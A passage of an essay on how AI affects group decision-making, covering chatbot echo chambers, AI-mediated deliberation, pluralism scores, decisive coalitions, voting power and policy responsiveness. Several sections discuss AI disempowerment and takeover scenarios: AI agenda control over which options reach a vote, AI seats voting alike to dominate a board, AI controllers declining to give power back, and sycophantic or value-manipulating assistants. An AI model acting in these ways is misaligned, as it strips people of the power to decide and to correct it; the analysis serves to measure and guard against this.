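Here a is the weight the chatbot gives each user's belief, and b is the weight each user gives the chatbot's. A weight of 1 means taking the other's belief as seriously as one's own. Above the threshold, the group is certain not to settle on the true value. With 100 users, the group crosses the threshold if both weights exceed 0.1. With 10,000, it does so if both exceed 0.01, although Qiu and colleagues note that people probably give less weight to a source as the group behind it grows.

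The result follows from strong assumptions. Users never talk to one another and never realise that their own views are coming back to them. The question is also assumed to have a true answer, which may not be the case for a question like "should the town buy buses?"

Qiu and colleagues then simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. A central authority summarised everyone's beliefs on a topic, and the simulated people consulted it and updated their views. On all four topics, their views converged near one end of the range of opinion. However, the model was told to trust the authority, and real people may be less compliant.

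The researchers analysed 837,989 real conversations from a site that offered access to ChatGPT's models for a year. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. In all three cases with data, the trend on their main measure turned downward when a new version replaced an old one. Over the whole period, though, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. When they followed the most active users individually, all six estimates pointed toward a loss of variety, but only two were statistically significant. New versions may also have changed what people used the site for. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and want randomised trials, perhaps with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

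This work does not test whether pluralistic answers would break the loop. In the simulation, the authority gave everyone a single summary. If a chatbot instead told residents how many of them wanted each option, it would be clearer that it was reporting their own opinions. They might then be less likely to treat its answer as new evidence.

### From separate opinions to a shared aim

The best evidence that AI can help a group find a joint position is *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024). The paper's system, the Habermas Machine, is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

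1. About five people each write a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age.
2. One language model drafts many statements for the group, and another predicts how each member would rank them.
3. The system counts these predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the leading statements.
4. Members rank them and criticise the winner, and the system repeats the process to produce a revised statement.

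The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one, 75 groups compared the system's statements with those of a member who acted as mediator. These mediators had some training but weren't professionals, and they could earn a bonus for writing the preferred statement. Participants preferred the system's statements 56% of the time, a modest margin.

The researchers also measured agreement before and after, as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question. This gap grew by about eight percentage points on average. One person changing sides in a group of five moves it by 40 points, so the average effect was equivalent to one switch in every five discussions. Opinions moved toward the majority more often than toward the minority, although the revised statements gave minority views more weight (0.36) than their share of the group (0.29).

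The most relevant result for pluralism metrics comes from a comparison group of 372 people who read and rated one another's opinions without mediation. Their agreement didn't change. A chatbot with high coverage provides roughly the same thing, a list of differing opinions, so varied views alone may not bring people together. But these participants might have come to understand one another better without changing sides, which the measure of agreement wouldn't detect.

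Tessler and colleagues repeated the exercise with a representative sample of 200 people over three weekly sessions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while opinion on Brexit didn't change. The researchers found no sign that bias in the system's statements had caused such shifts. But participants heard no expert testimony and the system can't check facts, so greater agreement doesn't show that people reasoned better.

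Some critics doubt that agreement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus can conflict with deliberation itself, even on Habermas's own theory. Leibo and colleagues go further and reject the idea that a society rests on a shared objective, citing the Habermas Machine. The machine's creators partly answer such objections by arguing that a group statement can record a disagreement and people can endorse it as fair. For example, residents who still disagree about buses could agree to hold a vote and accept the result.

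Using a mediator also involves choosing whose views count. In a follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain that the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that people endorsed, and that its operator can change the counting rule to give minorities more weight. They present this as a way to build in fairness, which it could be, but it also gives the operator influence over what the group appears to want.

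The follow-up considers whether such systems could let many people deliberate on equal terms, which is hard because large groups seldom have time to discuss things properly. The experiments used groups of about five, but the researchers expect newer models to handle hundreds of opinions. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies human attention as the remaining limit, since people must still read, write and return as a discussion develops. It proposes that AI representatives deliberate on their behalf. This would save residents time, but they might not hear the reasons their representatives exchange.

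### Shared agendas and false balance

Pluralistic answers might make joint decisions harder. A town can't settle on a plan unless residents are discussing roughly the same question with some of the same facts. If a chatbot talks to residents in the north about bus timetables and to those in the south about tax bills, both groups may like their answers but not know what the other cares about. Qiu and colleagues warn that personalising models merely replaces one large echo chamber with a small one for each user.

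Their formula suggests that small chambers are less likely to produce lock-in. With a single user, lock-in requires a × b to exceed 1, so either the user or the chatbot would have to trust the other more than itself. A very sycophantic chatbot might trust its user that much, but the condition is much harder to meet than with 100 users. The evidence from older technology is also mixed. Qiu and colleagues cite experiments in which recommender systems, which choose what people see online, created echo chambers, but they also cite opposing findings and inconclusive reviews.

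The problem's severity depends on the kind of pluralism. Steerable and distributional pluralism can both lead residents to hear about different options, whereas under Overton pluralism everyone gets the same list. Overton pluralism could therefore help give the town a common agenda, as long as the chatbot doesn't drop the other options when a resident reveals her preference.

But another complaint about coverage is that listing every view creates false balance. Giving three options equal space might suggest that they are equally popular, when buses have more than twice the support of parks. Worse, a chatbot might present a claim that the evidence contradicts as one side of a debate. Defenders reply that Overton pluralism includes only reasonable views. This rules out many bad cases, but popular errors can still count as reasonable under Sorensen and colleagues' definition.

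The Pluralistic Repair Score has a similar weakness. One of its test prompts contains the claim that vaccines cause autism. A model that firmly denied this and cited the evidence would score 0 unless it also marked a view as partial or admitted some limit to its knowledge. A third of the prompts contain broadly incorrect claims, so this could affect the results. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* itself warns that a model trained on the score might learn to add "some say X, others say Y" when no real alternative exists.

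A better answer would keep values and facts apart. It could present all three options, state how many residents support each, and say what the evidence shows about costs and passenger numbers. This would address much of the complaint about false balance and give residents a shared starting point. However, OvertonBench gives no separate credit for stating levels of support or getting facts right, so a developer who trained only for coverage would have little reason to produce such answers.

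### Testing the whole chain

The best-supported findings are that one-sided assistants shift opinions and that structured mediation can modestly increase agreement in small groups. There is preliminary evidence that feedback between models and users narrows the range of ideas. None of these studies varied how many views a model presented and then recorded what groups decided, so nobody has shown that a higher coverage score leads to better joint decisions.

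A trial could test this directly. Researchers would randomly assign groups of residents to a chatbot that argues for one option or to one that covers all three, with equally long and accurate answers. Each group would then try to agree on how to spend a sum of money. The researchers would record whether it succeeded, whether members could explain the case against their own choice, and whether the group came up with a new plan, such as a bus network with most of the new routes in the south.

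Suppose 40% of groups reach a plan with the one-sided chatbot, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 55%. They would need about 170 groups in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. With five people per group, that is 1,700 people across both conditions. The main experiments with the Habermas Machine involved 1,692 people, so a trial of this size is feasible.

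It would still not show whether institutions act on what people decide. Institutions can do so, at least without AI. Tessler, Evans and colleagues describe how consultation with patients and other members of the public led the United States to change its rule for allocating donated kidneys, though the process took 20 years. The rule now weighs ten factors.

To include this step, the researchers could have a sponsor promise half of the groups in each condition that it would fund whatever they agreed on, and treat the other groups' plans as advice. This would require at least twice as many groups. If the pluralistic chatbot improved the plans everywhere but changed the spending only where the sponsor had made a promise, the obstacle would be the decision rule, not the model. Because the promise would be part of the experiment, researchers would still have to study a real council to find out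 whether it listens.

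## How can a group's power to decide be measured?

We can ask who has the power to decide before asking whether a council listens to its residents. Counting the people who take part isn't enough to answer this. A thousand residents can be well informed, speak freely and vote, yet decide nothing together, because their votes might not add up to a coherent decision or somebody else's vote might always prevail.

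### How a group forms an aim

In philosophy, an agent is something that has aims and beliefs and acts on them. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can be an agent too, provided its procedures give it reasonably consistent aims and beliefs of its own. Having capable members doesn't guarantee this. Suppose three councillors agree that the town should buy buses if and only if residents would use them and the town can afford to run them.

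| | Would residents use them? | Can the town afford them? | Should the town buy them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First councillor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second councillor | Yes | No | No |
| Third councillor | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every councillor is consistent, but a majority accepts each condition and a majority rejects the bus purchase that follows from them. The council therefore buys the buses if it votes on the two conditions, but not if it votes directly on the purchase.

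A different voting rule can't fully remove the problem. List and Pettit proved that, on linked questions like these, no procedure can always give complete and consistent answers while accepting any consistent set of views from each member, treating all members alike, and deciding every question by the same rule, using only the members' answers to that question. A group has to relax one of these conditions, for example by voting only on the reasons, and whoever chooses the procedure may also determine the result.

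Even a consistent council might not be acting for the residents. In *We the People*, Collins and Lawford-Smith ask whether a country's whole population acts when its state signs a treaty or wages a war. They give arguments on both sides, based on how much the population controls the state, how unified the population is, and how much influence its individual members have. They suggest that the answer differs between liberal democracies. Control is probably the easiest of these factors to study formally, because a voting rule determines which groups can get their way.

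### Counting decisive coalitions

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) proposes a way to measure the power to decide in groups that include AI systems. The report, written for RAND, an American research organisation, builds on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. It describes decision-making in terms of decisive coalitions, which are sets of participants who can settle an outcome if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose to track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

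Suppose the town gives its surplus to a five-seat board that decides by majority. Any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. AI systems then take over the seats one at a time.

| Seats held by AI | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

With h human members, the number of all-human minimal coalitions is h × (h − 1) × (h − 2) ÷ 6. The first AI seat causes the largest drop, from ten to four. When AI systems hold two seats, people still have a majority on the board, but they can decide without AI only if all three of them agree. Once AI systems hold a third seat, people can't decide anything without AI support.

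The minimal coalitions have three members throughout, so a researcher who recorded only size would miss the change. A count of human seats would show a steady decline from five to two, but not when people lost the ability to decide by themselves. This is a good reason to track composition over time, as Moon and Boudreaux recommend, especially since each new AI seat might look harmless.

These measures also distinguish Alder from Birch, the two towns with identical opinions and chatbots. In Alder, any majority of residents that agrees on an option can get it, while in Birch even all the residents together can't change the spending. This difference appears on the day Birch adopts its automated budget system, which doesn't change any pluralism score.

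### Three ways to lose a decision

Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways AI can reduce people's collective power. In one, human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. For example, the town might cut its all-human board from five seats to three because software now does most of the paperwork. Every minimal coalition would still be all human, but the size of each would fall from three to two, and the number of them from ten to three.

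Under AI enfranchisement, AI systems themselves gain decision-making power, as when they take over seats on the board. The town doesn't have to appoint them formally. The software is in effect a member if, for example, the board's rules treat an AI risk assessment as a veto.

The third pathway is agenda control, where AI shapes which options reach the people who decide. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with Boudreaux, presents this as the subtlest of the three, because people don't know about the options that AI has excluded. It can be very powerful. Suppose all five members of the board are human and rank the options like this:

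| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Buses | Tax cut | Parks |
| Two | Tax cut | Parks | Buses |
| One | Parks | Buses | Tax cut |

Buses beat the tax cut by three votes to two, the tax cut beats parks by four to one, and parks beat buses by three to two. Software that chooses which two options go to a vote can therefore make any of the three win. Each time, a human majority prefers the winner to the other option on the ballot.

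Researchers who consider only the options on the ballot will still find ten all-human minimal coalitions, so they also have to ask who could get the missing option. When the software leaves out parks, the board can't choose parks even if all five members come to want them. A coverage score would show that an option is missing, but it would be 2/3 whichever pair the software chose, so it wouldn't show which result the software had favoured.

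Moon and Boudreaux also describe an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. The five-seat board reaches this state if three AI systems hold seats and always vote alike. The board then passes exactly the proposals those three support.

A board that always obeyed one human member would also meet this condition. So would a board that required unanimity, because its only minimal coalition is the whole membership and everyone has a veto. The end state is therefore alarming only when the coalition excludes most of the people affected.

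The condition also does not by itself make a loss permanent. In the interview, Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not recover: the AI systems in control would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from many connected institutions would be costly. These are plausible, but they depend on facts about particular institutions. If the town's residents can abolish the board at next month's meeting, they are still decisive about the rule, though not about this month's spending. Researchers should count coalitions at both levels.

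### Voting power when AI systems vote alike

The number of all-human coalitions doesn't show how much power each member has. For this, researchers can use the Banzhaf index, named after the lawyer John Banzhaf. A member is critical to a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without that member. Then:

voting power = coalitions to which a member is critical ÷ total of this number over all members

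On a board of five independent members, each is critical to six coalitions. The total is 30, so each has a fifth of the voting power.

Now suppose AI systems hold two seats and always vote the same way, so they act as one member with two votes. The pair is critical in six coalitions, those in which it joins one or two of the three humans. Each human is critical in only two, one with the AI pair and one with the other two humans. The AI pair therefore accounts for six of the 12 critical positions, which gives it half of the voting power, and each human has a sixth.

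The two AI systems would have had two fifths of the voting power between them if they had voted independently. Voting alike also reduces each human's chance of casting the deciding vote from 37.5% to 25%, assuming everyone else votes at random. With three AI seats, the two humans have 40% of the voting power between them if the AI systems vote independently and none if they vote alike.

Two AI members could easily vote alike if they ran on the same model. Different models might not be fully independent either, since Jiang and colleagues found that models from different developers often gave similar answers to open-ended prompts. A town that filled two seats with AI would therefore want to test how often the systems agreed, including when both were wrong.

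The Banzhaf index assumes that every combination of votes is equally likely, which is rarely true of real boards. If the three humans always voted together, they would have all the power, even though the board's makeup had not changed. If they were bitterly divided between north and south, the AI pair would decide most votes. To measure how much power members have in practice, researchers need voting records as well as the rules.

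Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions, at least in areas such as democratic government, military applications and critical infrastructure. On the board with three AI systems that vote alike, a rule that every winning majority must include at least one human would raise the two humans' joint voting power from zero to two fifths. They could then block a proposal by both voting against it, but they still couldn't pass one without the AI systems, so they couldn't set a new direction on their own.

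A human vote also contributes little if the person always approves what an AI system recommends. In the interview, Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide a range of decisions AI handles. Override rates are hard to interpret on their own. A fall from 5% to 1% could mean that the system makes fewer mistakes and reviewers still catch them all, or that reviewers have stopped reading the cases. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by sending reviewers recommendations that they ought to reject.

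### Indicators for an economy, a culture and a state

People exert much of their influence over society outside boards and other bodies with a fixed membership. For example, nobody votes on which songs become popular or which industries grow. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose separate indicators for the economy, culture and politics. The last column of the table below gives a harmless reason why each indicator might rise.

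| Area | Indicator | Innocent reason for a rise |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of national output, as a category separate from labour and capital | AI lets people produce more of what they want |
| Economy | Share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | Managers set the aims and can reverse the decisions |
| Economy | Amount that AI systems spend without supervision | Customers ask AI to buy routine goods within a budget |
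| Culture | Share of widely consumed content made mainly by AI | More people can turn their own ideas into films or music |
| Culture | Number and depth of people's relationships with AI | Isolated people gain company without losing friends |
| Politics | Complexity of legislation | Laws add protections for unusual cases |
| Politics | Role of AI in legal processes, policymaking and the security services | Officials answer the public faster and more accurately |

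Kulveit and colleagues would also study links between the areas, such as AI's part in lobbying and financial regulation, because economic power can become political power. For culture, they suggest testing how well models can write persuasively, affect people emotionally or create new ideologies. These tests would measure capabilities that could weaken human influence, though a model might have them for some time before anyone used them that way.

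The main difficulty is that most of these indicators measure how much AI does, while the concern is what people can no longer do. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* makes this objection to many proposals. If AI writes all of a company's code, the programmers may have lost control of their work, or they may be building things they could never have built before. The adoption figure would be the same in both cases. Kulveit and colleagues themselves list how to distinguish helpful augmentation from harmful displacement as an open research question.

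*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* recommends supplementing adoption figures with other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a particular job. Researchers could ask whether these people can still predict what a system will do and whether they feel less in control. Self-reports are limited because people can be content with an arrangement they don't understand. But they could help researchers decide which of two companies with the same adoption figure to examine more closely.

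People can also lose influence while adoption stays low. A town might use AI only to choose which proposals reach the board, which would barely affect the economic figures. The indicators are therefore better for finding places to investigate than for measuring steering capacity directly.

### Control without understanding

Information theory offers a way to measure what people can do without counting how much AI does. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed in 2005 to define an agent's empowerment as the greatest amount of information that its actions can carry into its future surroundings:

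empowerment = maximum of I(A; S)

Here A is the agent's action, S is the later situation, and I is their mutual information, which is how much knowing the action reveals about the later situation, in bits. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions.

Suppose Alder's residents have three joint actions, and each reliably leads to a different option. Their empowerment over the surplus is log₂(3), or about 1.58 bits. In Birch, every action leads to buses, so the residents' empowerment is zero. Like the coalition measures, this one would fall as soon as Birch adopted its automated system. Researchers can also use it where there are no votes to count, if they know how actions affect outcomes. That is very hard to work out for a whole economy.

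A high empowerment value doesn't guarantee useful control. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of an AI that hands someone a remote control for the universe without explaining what the buttons do. If Alder's residents had to press one of three unlabelled buttons, each of which funded a different option, their empowerment would still be 1.58 bits, because their choice would completely determine the result. But they would get the option they wanted only a third of the time, as they would in a lottery.

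If the buttons did the same thing every year, the residents could learn from experience. They couldn't do that with a decision they make only once, such as whether to sell the town's water supply. Experience also wouldn't help much if the consequences took decades to appear, or if an AI system kept changing how it responded to instructions. For a fuller measure, researchers would ask people to predict what each choice would lead to and then check their predictions.

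The remote-control example also shows why a developer shouldn't simply train an AI to maximise people's empowerment in this formal sense, because the AI might give them more buttons when they need better explanations.

### Why individual scores don't add up

Formal empowerment can also show why a group's power isn't the sum of its members' powers. A board of five people voting on whether to buy buses can jointly choose yes or no, so its joint empowerment is one bit. If all five vote yes, no member can change the result alone, so each has an empowerment of zero when the other votes are fixed. If they vote yes by three to two, each of the three people in the majority can reverse the result, so each has one bit. The individual values add up to zero in the first case and three bits in the second, but the group's empowerment is one bit in both.

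Most tests of how AI affects human agency look at individuals. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) measures six behaviours of AI assistants that affect a user's agency, such as not manipulating the user's values. Language models simulate the users' requests, check them, and evaluate the assistants' answers. The assistants showed low to moderate support for human agency, with large differences between developers. Models from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, supported agency most overall but did worst at avoiding value manipulation, a weakness that a single total score would have hidden. Models that were more capable or better at following instructions didn't consistently do better.

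*Who's in Charge?* analysed 1.5 million real consumer conversations with Claude from a single week in December 2025, using methods designed to protect users' privacy. About one in 300 contained signs that the user was severely vulnerable. About one in 1,300 had the potential for severe reality distortion, where the user could come away with a badly mistaken picture of the world. At that rate, the study estimates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of this kind daily. Cases where the harm seemed to have happened were rarer.

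The overall rate depends on what people use the chatbot for. Software development made up about 40% of the interactions and carried little risk, while riskier subjects made up a smaller share. If programmers doubled their use and nobody else changed theirs, the overall rate would fall even though vulnerable users would be no safer.

These studies can identify harm to users, which matters whether or not it affects the town's decisions. But neither measures who decides what happens to everyone, so Birch's chatbot could do well on both.

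Small effects on individuals can also combine into a large effect on the group. Suppose 52% of residents favour the tax cut over buses, and a chatbot persuades one in 20 of them to switch. Support for the tax cut falls to 49.4%, and buses win. The chatbot changed fewer than 3% of residents' votes, and it might be that no single conversation seems severe enough to count as disempowering. If it had changed the same number of votes but equally in both directions, the result would have stayed the same.

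People can gain individually while their group loses something they all rely on. In an economic model described by MIT, AI gives people accurate information, so they put less effort into learning for themselves. That effort also adds to the community's general knowledge, so this knowledge shrinks when everyone relies on AI. In the model, moderately accurate AI can be a net benefit, but with very accurate AI the loss of shared knowledge outweighs the individual gains. There can also be a tipping point, a level of general knowledge the community has to stay above. This result is theoretical, and its practical importance depends on how much less effort people actually put into learning and whether AI can supply the knowledge they no longer share.

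AI can still increase individuals' agency. Boudreaux says in the RAND interview that it has increased his, because he can now write apps and build simulations that he couldn't before. A town full of people with such abilities might organise better and challenge its council more effectively, but that depends on what they can achieve together, which researchers have to measure separately.

### Delegation to AI that serves people well

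Under many of these measures, a growing role for AI is a warning sign. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on Kulveit and colleagues' argument, objects that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good for people. Human decision-makers can be selfish, closed-minded or incompetent. If AI systems understood people's interests better and acted on them more reliably, delegating to them could increase people's effective control, and refusing could be a serious mistake.

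As a made-up example, suppose the town makes 200 spending decisions a year. Residents have time to vote on ten, and get what most of them want each time. Officials make the other 190 and do what most residents would want in 60% of them, so 124 of the 200 decisions match what most residents want. If AI delegates made all 200 and followed residents' wishes in 90% of cases, the total would be 180, although residents would no longer vote on any decisions.

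Delegates could also help people vote more often. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* describes hypothetical ballots with hundreds of questions, which voters could manage with AI's help. The article acknowledges that this depends on many assumptions about trust. Nobody has shown that AI delegates would come close to 90% on real public decisions, where residents often haven't yet formed a view for a delegate to follow.

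Still, the objection is right that how much people delegate is a poor measure of how much power they have lost. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accepts that delegation alone doesn't amount to disempowerment, since people may keep effective decision rights, be able to replace the system, and have institutions that can revise the arrangement. Disempowerment depends on whose decision stands when residents and their AI delegates disagree. If the residents can overrule the delegates, a majority of residents is still a decisive coalition, and the AI is their tool. If they can't, the AI is a decisive participant, even if it has followed their wishes so far.

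The objection also concerns who would gain power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that, if AI is aligned, the people who own capital, run AI companies or lead governments will probably keep control while most others lose it. Its author guesses that a future in which aligned AI leaves everyone disempowered is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This is only a guess, but it exposes a weakness in any measure that only separates humans from AI. If one company controls three AI seats on the town's board, the company's managers hold the power. If the company instead pays five human members to vote as it wishes, every coalition on the board is human, but the residents are no better off. Researchers therefore need to record who controls each seat and whether those people answer to the town.

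The notes also suggest that people could deal with gradual disempowerment as it emerges, perhaps with the help of powerful AI, because it would develop more slowly than a coup or an AI takeover. People would have to notice the change while they could still act on it. For example, residents may keep a legal right to overrule their delegates but forget how the budget works, so they can't tell when to use that right. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping expertise and institutional knowledge. A board that relied on AI could test this by preparing one month's budget without it.

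## Do outcomes change when people want something else, and how would we know?

Residents who have the right to overrule their council's decisions can still seldom get what they want, and they can go on getting most of what they want after losing that right. Researchers therefore have to look at outcomes as well as at who can decide. Congruence is how often outcomes match what most people want, whatever the reason. Responsiveness is how much outcomes change because people's wishes change.

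Suppose an automated system makes 100 yes-or-no spending decisions for the town, using fixed criteria and no information about what residents want. Its criteria happen to favour the majority's choice in 80 cases, so its congruence is 80%. In the other 20, it decides against the majority. The table compares this system with two that sometimes follow the majority when their criteria favour the other choice.

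| What the system does in a conflict | Cases without conflict | Conflicts | Conflicts the majority wins | Congruence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never gives way | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80% |
| Gives way half of the time | 60 | 40 | 20 | 80% |
| Gives way a quarter of the time | 60 | 40 | 10 | 70% |

The system with the lowest congruence gives residents some influence, while a system with 80% gives them none.

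Winning conflicts isn't proof of influence either. A system that tossed a coin in every conflict would give the majority half of them. What matters is whether the outcome would have been different if residents had wanted something else:

responsiveness = chance of a yes when most residents want it − chance of a yes when most don't

To measure whether outcomes change when people want something else, everything else about the decision has to stay the same. The result is 0 for a coin flip and for fixed criteria, and 1 for a council that always follows the majority.

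Scores for matching a population's opinions have the same fault as congruence, because a chatbot whose answers never change can score perfectly as long as the population happens to agree with it.

Congruence is still worth recording, because it is easier to measure and a very low figure suggests that something is wrong. Scudder and Grillos, a political theorist and a political scientist, suggest comparing it between countries, periods, issues and groups. They reject zero as a baseline because officials and citizens often share views to begin with, and full congruence as a target because a majority might want to strip a minority of its political rights.

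### Whose opinions predict American policy

Political scientists usually estimate responsiveness as a slope. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, gives the standard formula:

policy = α + β × public support + error

Here β measures how much more likely a policy becomes as support for it rises. A high α means people get more of a policy than they want, however responsive the government is.

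The best-known estimates use data that Martin Gilens collected on 1,779 policies proposed in the United States between 1981 and 2002. He used polls to estimate support for each proposal at the 10th, 50th and 90th income percentiles, and recorded whether it became law within four years. He also recorded the positions of 43 interest groups.

Gilens and Benjamin Page analysed these data in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). On its own, support among people with average incomes predicted policy with a coefficient of 0.64. When the model also included the affluent and interest groups, that coefficient fell to 0.03, compared with 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. They concluded that average citizens had almost no independent influence. "Affluent" here means the 90th percentile of income, which Enns puts at a family income of just over $155,000 in 2022, about what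 two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn. The data therefore can't show how much influence billionaires have.

Bashir (2015) challenged the statistical basis of the finding. Enns (2015) disputed its meaning, arguing in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that policy ended up about where it would have been if politicians had followed the middle class and ignored the affluent, even on issues where the two groups' levels of support differed. Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* that this kind of agreement isn't enough. In *Reconsidering the Middle*, Enns answered that the similarity between the groups was real, and that headlines about politicians ignoring average Americans might discourage people from taking part and so reduce their actual influence.

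Gilens is right about influence, because people who get their way only when richer people agree are like the residents who win 80 decisions and lose every conflict. But this doesn't show that average Americans are in that position. Middle-income and affluent groups' support for policies correlated at 0.94, so it is very hard to tell which group policy followed.

One remedy is to study only cases where groups disagree. In his 2012 book, Gilens looked at the 723 proposals on which support among the poorest and most affluent groups differed by more than ten percentage points. The slope was 0.46 for the affluent and 0.02 for the poor, which looks like strong evidence that policy ignored the poor.

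Enns shows that this remedy can mislead. He simulated 1,000 datasets in which both groups had equal influence, then applied Gilens's method. The typical slope was 0.49 for the affluent and −0.01 for the poor, almost the same as in the real data.

To see how this happens, suppose the town council considers equal numbers of four kinds of proposal, and the two halves of town always disagree by 20 points.

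| Northern support | Southern support | Share of proposals the council adopts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 40% |
| 70% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 50% | 30% |
| 50% | 70% | 40% |

The first two rows contain proposals that the north likes more, and the last two contain proposals that the south likes more. Within each pair, adoption rises by ten points when southern support rises by 20. But if we sort the proposals by southern support alone, the council adopts 40% of them at every level and seems to ignore the south. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within separate groups disappears when we combine them.

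Two explanations fit every row of this record exactly. The council may follow only the north, with a chance of adopting a proposal equal to 15% plus half of northern support. Or it may give both halves equal weight, while proposals that the north prefers have a ten-point advantage for some other reason, perhaps because they are cheaper.

Enns also concludes that the American data can't establish whether policy responds to the poor, the middle or the affluent. After he corrects for the paradox, the slopes are 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent, but his simulations show that the correction would give roughly equal slopes even if policy followed only one of the two groups. He finds the same problem in studies claiming that policy ignores women.

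The data are more informative about the public as a whole, because its preferences are only weakly related to those of interest groups. In a model that includes both, the coefficient was 3.11 for the general public and 2.37 for business groups, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This is better evidence that public opinion matters than that the public is powerless, though Enns doesn't claim that the model is certainly correct.

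### When opinion follows policy

Policy can also affect opinion. In the thermostatic model, which the political scientist Christopher Wlezien developed in the 1990s, people ask for more of something when they have too little and for less when they have too much, much as a thermostat turns the heating on and off. A simple version has two equations:

demand for more = level people want − current level

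next year's change in policy = r × demand for more

Suppose residents want ten bus routes and the town has six, so demand is 4. If r is 0.5, the council adds two routes in the first year and one in the second, and demand falls to 2 and then to 1. Support for more buses would fall in surveys while spending rose. A researcher who compared the two might conclude that the council was defying its residents, even though it was moving toward the ten routes they had wanted all along.

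A system that adds two routes every year, regardless of what residents want, would do exactly what the responsive council did in the first year. After four years the town would have 14 routes and residents would want fewer, but the system would keep adding them. To tell the system and the council apart, researchers have to track opinion and policy long enough to see whether policy changes direction when public opinion does.

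A randomised experiment can establish causation more directly. Before a special session of New Mexico's legislature in 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed voters about a proposal it would consider. They sent some legislators the survey results for their own districts. Those legislators were more likely to vote in line with local opinion than those who didn't receive the results. Because the recipients were chosen at random, the difference is evidence that learning about local opinion changed votes.

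This was one session in one state, and it doesn't show how often legislators ordinarily follow opinion. But it suggests that some legislators go against their constituents' wishes because they misjudge them. Scudder and Grillos cite research in which legislative staff systematically misperceived constituents' opinions, especially when the staff regularly received information from business groups. An AI system that summarises public comments for a council could correct such mistakes or introduce new ones.

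### Changing what an AI system receives

Researchers can rerun an AI system with different inputs, which they can't do with an election. Suppose the town's council uses a language model to summarise residents' comments and recommend how to spend the surplus. Researchers copy the real comments and edit the copy so that some supporters of buses support the tax cut instead. They keep everything else the same, including the length and quality of the comments and the cost of each option. They run the system 20 times on each set, because a model can give different answers to the same input.

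| | Buses 50%, tax cut 30%, parks 20% | Buses 30%, tax cut 50%, parks 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Summary ranks the tax cut first | 0 of 20 runs | 20 of 20 runs |
| System recommends the tax cut | 1 of 20 runs | 3 of 20 runs |

The summary is fully responsive, but the chance that the system recommends a tax cut rises by only ten percentage points. Residents who read the summary would think the system had taken account of their views, although those views had barely affected its advice.

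Researchers would also vary support for the tax cut in small steps to find where the recommendation changes. If the system switches at around 50%, it roughly follows the majority. If it switches only at 80%, it has a strong default that residents can still overcome. A default can be justified, for example when one option costs far more or would break the law, but the council ought to know how strong it is.

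Some changes to the comments, such as reordering them, should not affect the recommendation. If they do, the test may be measuring noise. But a relevant fact should matter even when only one person raises it. If a single resident points out that the site of the proposed bus depot floods every winter, a good system would tell the council, however many comments favour buses. To test for this, researchers need to add a relevant fact instead of changing the number of supporters.

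This method also avoids the problem in Gilens's data because researchers can set each group's opinion separately. The next table shows how often a system might recommend buses over the tax cut.

| | Most southerners want buses | Most southerners want the tax cut |
|---|---|---|
| Most northerners want buses | 95% | 90% |
| Most northerners want the tax cut | 15% | 10% |

A change in northern opinion moves the result by 80 points, compared with five for a change in southern opinion. If north and south had nearly always agreed, an analysis of past decisions could not have separated their effects this clearly.

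The test covers only the recommendation, but councillors make the final decision. Researchers could give councillors different recommendations in a practice exercise, or randomly assign many councils to receive either an AI summary or the full comments. They shouldn't send invented comments to a real consultation, because that would distort the public influence they are trying to measure.

### Accuracy and the reasons behind decisions

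Weller and Barkett use a related method to compare language models with organisations. A model's accuracy resembles congruence, because it measures how often the model and the organisation reach the same decision. Their process-alignment score instead compares feature weights, which show what a decision depends on. These weights are slopes, like β in the policy formula.

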